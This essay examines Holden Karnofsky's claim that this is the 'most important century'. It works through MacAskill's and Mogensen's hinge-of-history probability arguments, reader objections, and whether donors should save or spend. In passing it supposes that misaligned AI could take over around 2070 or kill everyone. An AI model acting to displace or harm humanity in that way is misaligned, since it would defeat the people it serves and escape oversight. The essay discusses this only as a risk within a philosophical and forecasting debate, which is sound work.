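In the November post, Karnofsky also considers what would remain if lock-in were impossible. PASTA could still arrive, and digital people or misaligned AI could still replace humans as the main force in world events, even if nothing stayed settled over the following billions of years. The first meaning would hold, because this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape that change. Karnofsky cares more about whether the series draws attention to neglected issues than about whether its title turns out to be true. He therefore considers lock-in a less important weak point than full automation, since both meanings could fail if full automation doesn't happen.

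Without lasting effects, the 21st century would have no special importance for beings who lived a billion years later, so the second meaning of "most important century" would largely not hold.

The first meaning would also lose some of its force, though how much depends on what replaced humans. If the successors were digital people, the rules chosen for the first hundred volunteers might have almost no effect on their descendants a million years later. If misaligned AI killed everyone, the loss would be permanent even without error correction, and even if the AI's own civilization never stopped changing.

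## Objections to calling any century the most important

Calling this century the most important compares it with every other century, so the claim could be false even if AI speeds up history and some of the results last for billions of years. Philosophers were debating a similar claim before Karnofsky wrote his series. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He made this claim in passing and never argued for it at length.

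MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, put the claim in a form he could test. He defines the "influentialness" of a time as how much expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. This depends partly on what people know, so in his example, a hunter-gatherer who could have redirected the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a "pivotal" time but not an influential one. The hinge of history hypothesis is then that people alive today are among the most influential ever, perhaps the top million, in a civilization that will one day settle other stars.

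### The odds against any one century

MacAskill starts by assuming that, before looking at any evidence, you should consider yourself equally likely to be anyone. Your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. If humans settled 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars as densely as Earth, there would be a trillion trillion people to come. Your chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row.

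MacAskill thinks "we are the most influential people ever" is a suspicious conclusion because poor reasoning would explain it better than its truth would. Improbability alone isn't suspicious, since any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely unlikely and nobody is surprised to see one. But someone who dealt every suit in perfect order would suspect that nobody had shuffled. People notice what is happening around them, and those who worry about a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin that the chance to conquer the rival Chinese states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer them, and its dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

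The writer Freddie deBoer makes a popular version of the argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He points out that only about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. But 7% is a large share for one moment in such a long history. If influence were spread at random, there would be a 7% chance that the most influential person so far is alive today. MacAskill's number is tiny almost entirely because it includes people who don't exist yet.

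Karnofsky raised the same objection to his own hypothesis in the August 2021 "burden of proof" post, counting centuries instead of people. He said it came close to capturing his biggest past hesitation. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on whom you count as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

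Karnofsky replies that we don't have to treat this century as a random one. If humanity's descendants have billions of years ahead of them, people alive now are among the very first. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilization to begin sometime in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for its launch. A 10% chance of a launch within the next 100 centuries gives the same figure.

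He admits that this still leaves him about 100 times short of his "15–30%". The usual way to measure such a gap is with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the starting odds by this factor gives the new odds. A chance of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, so the evidence has to supply:

- a factor of about 180 to reach 15%, since (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × 999 ≈ 176;
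- a factor of about 430 to reach 30%, since (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 999 ≈ 428.

For comparison, MacAskill says a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Five independent trials like that with the same result would together give a factor of 243. So Karnofsky needs a lot of evidence, but far less than he would need to get from 1 in 10 million to 15%, which would take a factor of 1.8 million.

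Much of that evidence is that people have started trying to build AI. The "semi-informative priors" report used little else to reach its 20% estimate, which is enough to make the second meaning 5% likely. Getting from 5% to 15% requires only about a threefold increase. But this reasoning holds only if a galactic civilization is as likely to follow from PASTA as Karnofsky says. A critic who accepts the AI forecast can still argue from the base rate that those conditional odds should be lower.

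MacAskill accepts part of Karnofsky's reply. He agrees that living on a single planet, in a small civilization, may give people unusual influence over what follows. He also thinks today's economic growth can't last, because at 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. If there were a 50% chance that they live within the next 5,000 years, spread evenly across those centuries, each century would have a 1% chance, ten times Karnofsky's starting point.

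MacAskill doesn't accept that anything favours this century over the next few. He expects later people to have more influence because they will know more. An educated European in 1600 thought that piles of straw produced mice, had no idea how long the future might be, and held moral beliefs that most people now reject. MacAskill would have wanted that person to save money for us, and by the same reasoning we should save for our successors. Lock-in would break this trend, however, because if someone fixed the world's values in 2090, wiser people in 2300 would have little influence.

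### Why short futures matter

MacAskill builds humanity's survival into his version of the hypothesis, whereas Parfit thought the present mattered largely because humanity might not survive. Andreas Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that if we knew MacAskill's version was true, there would be no urgency about preventing extinction this century, because we would know that humanity was going to last.

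Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, and shows that the prior is then no longer tiny. If N is the number of future people in millions, the chance of being in the top million is the expected value of 1/N, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. Suppose a raffle has sold either 10 tickets or 1,000, with equal probability, and you hold one. Your chance of winning is the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 20, even though the expected number of tickets is 505.

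In Mogensen's example, today's 7.7 billion people have a 10% chance of being the final generation. The top million would be 1 in 7,700 of them. Even if the other 90% of the probability goes to futures with a trillion trillion people, this possibility alone gives a prior of at least 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

The correction strengthens the case for Karnofsky's first meaning much more than for his second. Nearly all of the higher prior comes from futures in which humanity ends soon, and the end of civilization is one way the first meaning could come true. The second meaning requires a civilization that fills the galaxy for billions of years, which rules out the short futures and again leaves an enormous number of people, or centuries, to compare with ours.

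The first meaning also needs a different starting point from Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000, which was the chance of launching a galactic civilization. Humans can lose their place as the main force whether or not anyone ever leaves Earth. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that hasn't happened in N tries a chance of 1 in N + 2 on the next. Humans have kept their place through about 100 centuries of civilization, so the rule gives about 1% for this one. Reaching 30% from there means multiplying the odds by 43, rather than the 430 needed from 1 in 1,000. Counting 2,000 centuries of human existence instead would raise the factor to about 860. The result depends heavily on the starting date, but not on how many people might someday live around other stars.

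### Later revolutions and earlier centuries

In August 2021, a reader commenting on the "burden of proof" post objected that the series tended to conflate "transformative AI is coming this century" with "this century is the most important century". The reader argued that AI could be as big as the Industrial Revolution and still be one of many such revolutions on the way to a stable galactic civilization. If five more of equal size were coming, AI would have a one in six chance of being picked at random as the most important. The reader thought the number of later revolutions could change the probability of Karnofsky's claim by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but would barely affect what people should do now, and suggested arguing instead that AI will be "really, really big".

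Another commenter agreed that some future revolution would more likely than not matter as much as AI, but saw a good chance that AI would speed up progress enough to bring a large share of later revolutions into this century. If there were five later revolutions and four came before 2100, this century would contain five of the six, counting AI, and it would hardly matter which was biggest.

Karnofsky answered that he had tried to keep the claims apart and had given them separate probabilities. He conceded that the August post was somewhat confusing, because in places he defends "most important century" while arguing about when AI will arrive. The reader apologized for missing the distinction.

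The reader also suggested that earlier centuries might have offered better chances to influence AI, for instance during the West's rise to dominance, the world wars, or the Cold War. Karnofsky pointed to his footnote on the chaotic effects of earlier actions, in the Cold Takes supplement. That is a good answer for the medieval monk and for MacAskill's hunter-gatherer.

Being closer to the transition probably does give people more control over it, but this is a weaker answer for the Cold War, since the advantage over 1960 is much smaller than the advantage over 1600. MacAskill notes that the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had already identified possible risks from AI. An American or Soviet leader in 1960 couldn't have chosen the rules for the first digital people, but could have guessed that the winner of the Cold War would have more say over later technology. MacAskill still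 thinks there was little anyone could do decades ago about misaligned AI.

Karnofsky and the reader continued to disagree about lock-in. The reader had seen no persuasive general argument that lock-in would happen this century, and could imagine a transition to a post-human world that left most technological progress for later. Karnofsky wanted to include lock-in in his case without resting the whole case on it.

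### A headline that may be literally false

One reader proposed describing the century as one with more change than any period since, say, the invention of agriculture. Change is easier to picture than importance, and historians could try to compare amounts of it. Karnofsky found the idea interesting but kept his headline. He had considered something like "extraordinarily important century" but decided it didn't convey how strong the claim was. Given what most readers already believe, he thought "most important century" would leave them with a more accurate impression, even if the claim turned out to be false.

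Karnofsky makes the same point in the last part of the supplement, on the "holistic intent" of the phrase. He says he chose it largely as a wake-up call, to draw attention to the feeling of alarm that PASTA might arrive this century and lead to a radically unfamiliar future. He says he could be right about that future but wrong about the label if, for example, something even more remarkable happened 5 billion years from now, or our world turned out to be a computer simulation. In either case, he would still consider the general idea of the series "importantly right".

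The series title, "Most Important Century", can mislead readers who take it literally. With a 15–30% chance of being true, the claim is more likely false than true, but the title doesn't include the word "could".

One critic thought the problem went deeper. This critic had first read the posts as drafts, in a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later wrote an essay accusing Karnofsky of putting persuasion ahead of clarity. Three of the complaints concern the phrase itself:

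- Karnofsky gives no criterion for deciding which of two centuries is more important.
- He mixes his definition with his argument. The first meaning is "most important century" *due to* humans losing their place as the main force, so the reason for the claim is already part of what the claim means.
- He falls back on the "holistic" intent when someone challenges the phrase, yet keeps using it as though it were literally true.

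The first complaint is mostly right. The essay quotes the "15–30%" from the August post and objects that such numbers appear unsystematically, but it omits the 50% and 25% in the supplement, where Karnofsky gives a probability for each meaning. He also begins to give a criterion there, calling this century the best opportunity humans will have to influence a large future after them. But he doesn't provide any way to measure that opportunity. Someone who thought the 18th century had offered a better one, because industrialization began then, would have nothing to calculate and could only compare intuitions with him.

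The second complaint identifies a real flaw, but it is easy to repair. Karnofsky could define the most important century as the one in which people can most influence the long-run future, using MacAskill's influentialness as the measure, and then argue separately that the arrival of PASTA would make this century the most important. This would make the claim harder to defend, because showing that humans lose their place this century would no longer be enough. Karnofsky would also have to show that people could foresee how to affect the outcome, and he ended the series by saying it was very unclear which actions would help.

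Karnofsky has said in advance that he doesn't need the word "most." This fallback protects only that word from refutation, which is less than the critic suggests. If humans still do most scientific research in 2100, his picture of the century will have been wrong. His account of the consequences will also have been wrong if AI does all the research and the world stays much as it is.

### Whether "most" changes what anyone should do

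MacAskill thinks the word "most" matters because people who want to do good can invest their money and spend it at a better time. At a 5% return after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years. If we ignore diminishing returns, spending the $1,000 today is better only if a dollar does more than about 17,000 times as much good now as it will then. Even if the present is enormously influential, saving could still be better if a more influential time is coming.

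The argument for saving money for a more important time assumes that the money will still be useful then. If misaligned AI takes over in 2070, a charitable fund meant for 2220 will help no one. MacAskill accepts that only times our savings can reach are relevant, and considers limiting the comparison to the next 1,000 years. He still doubts that today would rank first. But under Karnofsky's first meaning, the period in which human savings can make a difference may end this century. A more remarkable event in 5 billion years would then make the "most important century" claim false without giving anyone a reason to save for it.

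Even if this is the most important century, donors would still have to decide when to spend before the transition. Someone who expects PASTA in ten years could turn $1,000 into about $1,630 by investing it until then. Waiting would be worthwhile if a dollar spent at the end of the decade did at least 61% as much good as a dollar spent today. The later dollar might do more good if people understood the risks better by then, or far less if the important decisions had already been made.

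MacAskill has moved much closer to Karnofsky's view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an explosion in research. Asked about his earlier scepticism, he contrasted reasoning from base rates and long-run trends with reasoning about how things work in detail. From informally keeping track, he thought the detailed reasoning had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI progress. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, don't share many of his new views.

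Those successes show that people can sometimes predict dramatic change a few years ahead. They give much less support to predictions about which century will matter most over billions of years, because nobody has ever been able to check such a prediction. MacAskill's other reason addresses his earlier objection more directly. In 2020 he had found nothing that set the present apart from the next few centuries. He now expects unusually rapid progress in the next five to ten years, which would set it apart. He expects this because investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once.

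MacAskill's practical advice has changed too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't leave every problem to the more capable AI systems of the future and should start preparing now. The steps it lists include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group can seize lasting power, and building AI tools that help people make decisions together. The case for starting now depends on these problems arriving before anyone wiser can deal with them. That case would be just as strong if some century in the distant future turned out to be more important than this one.
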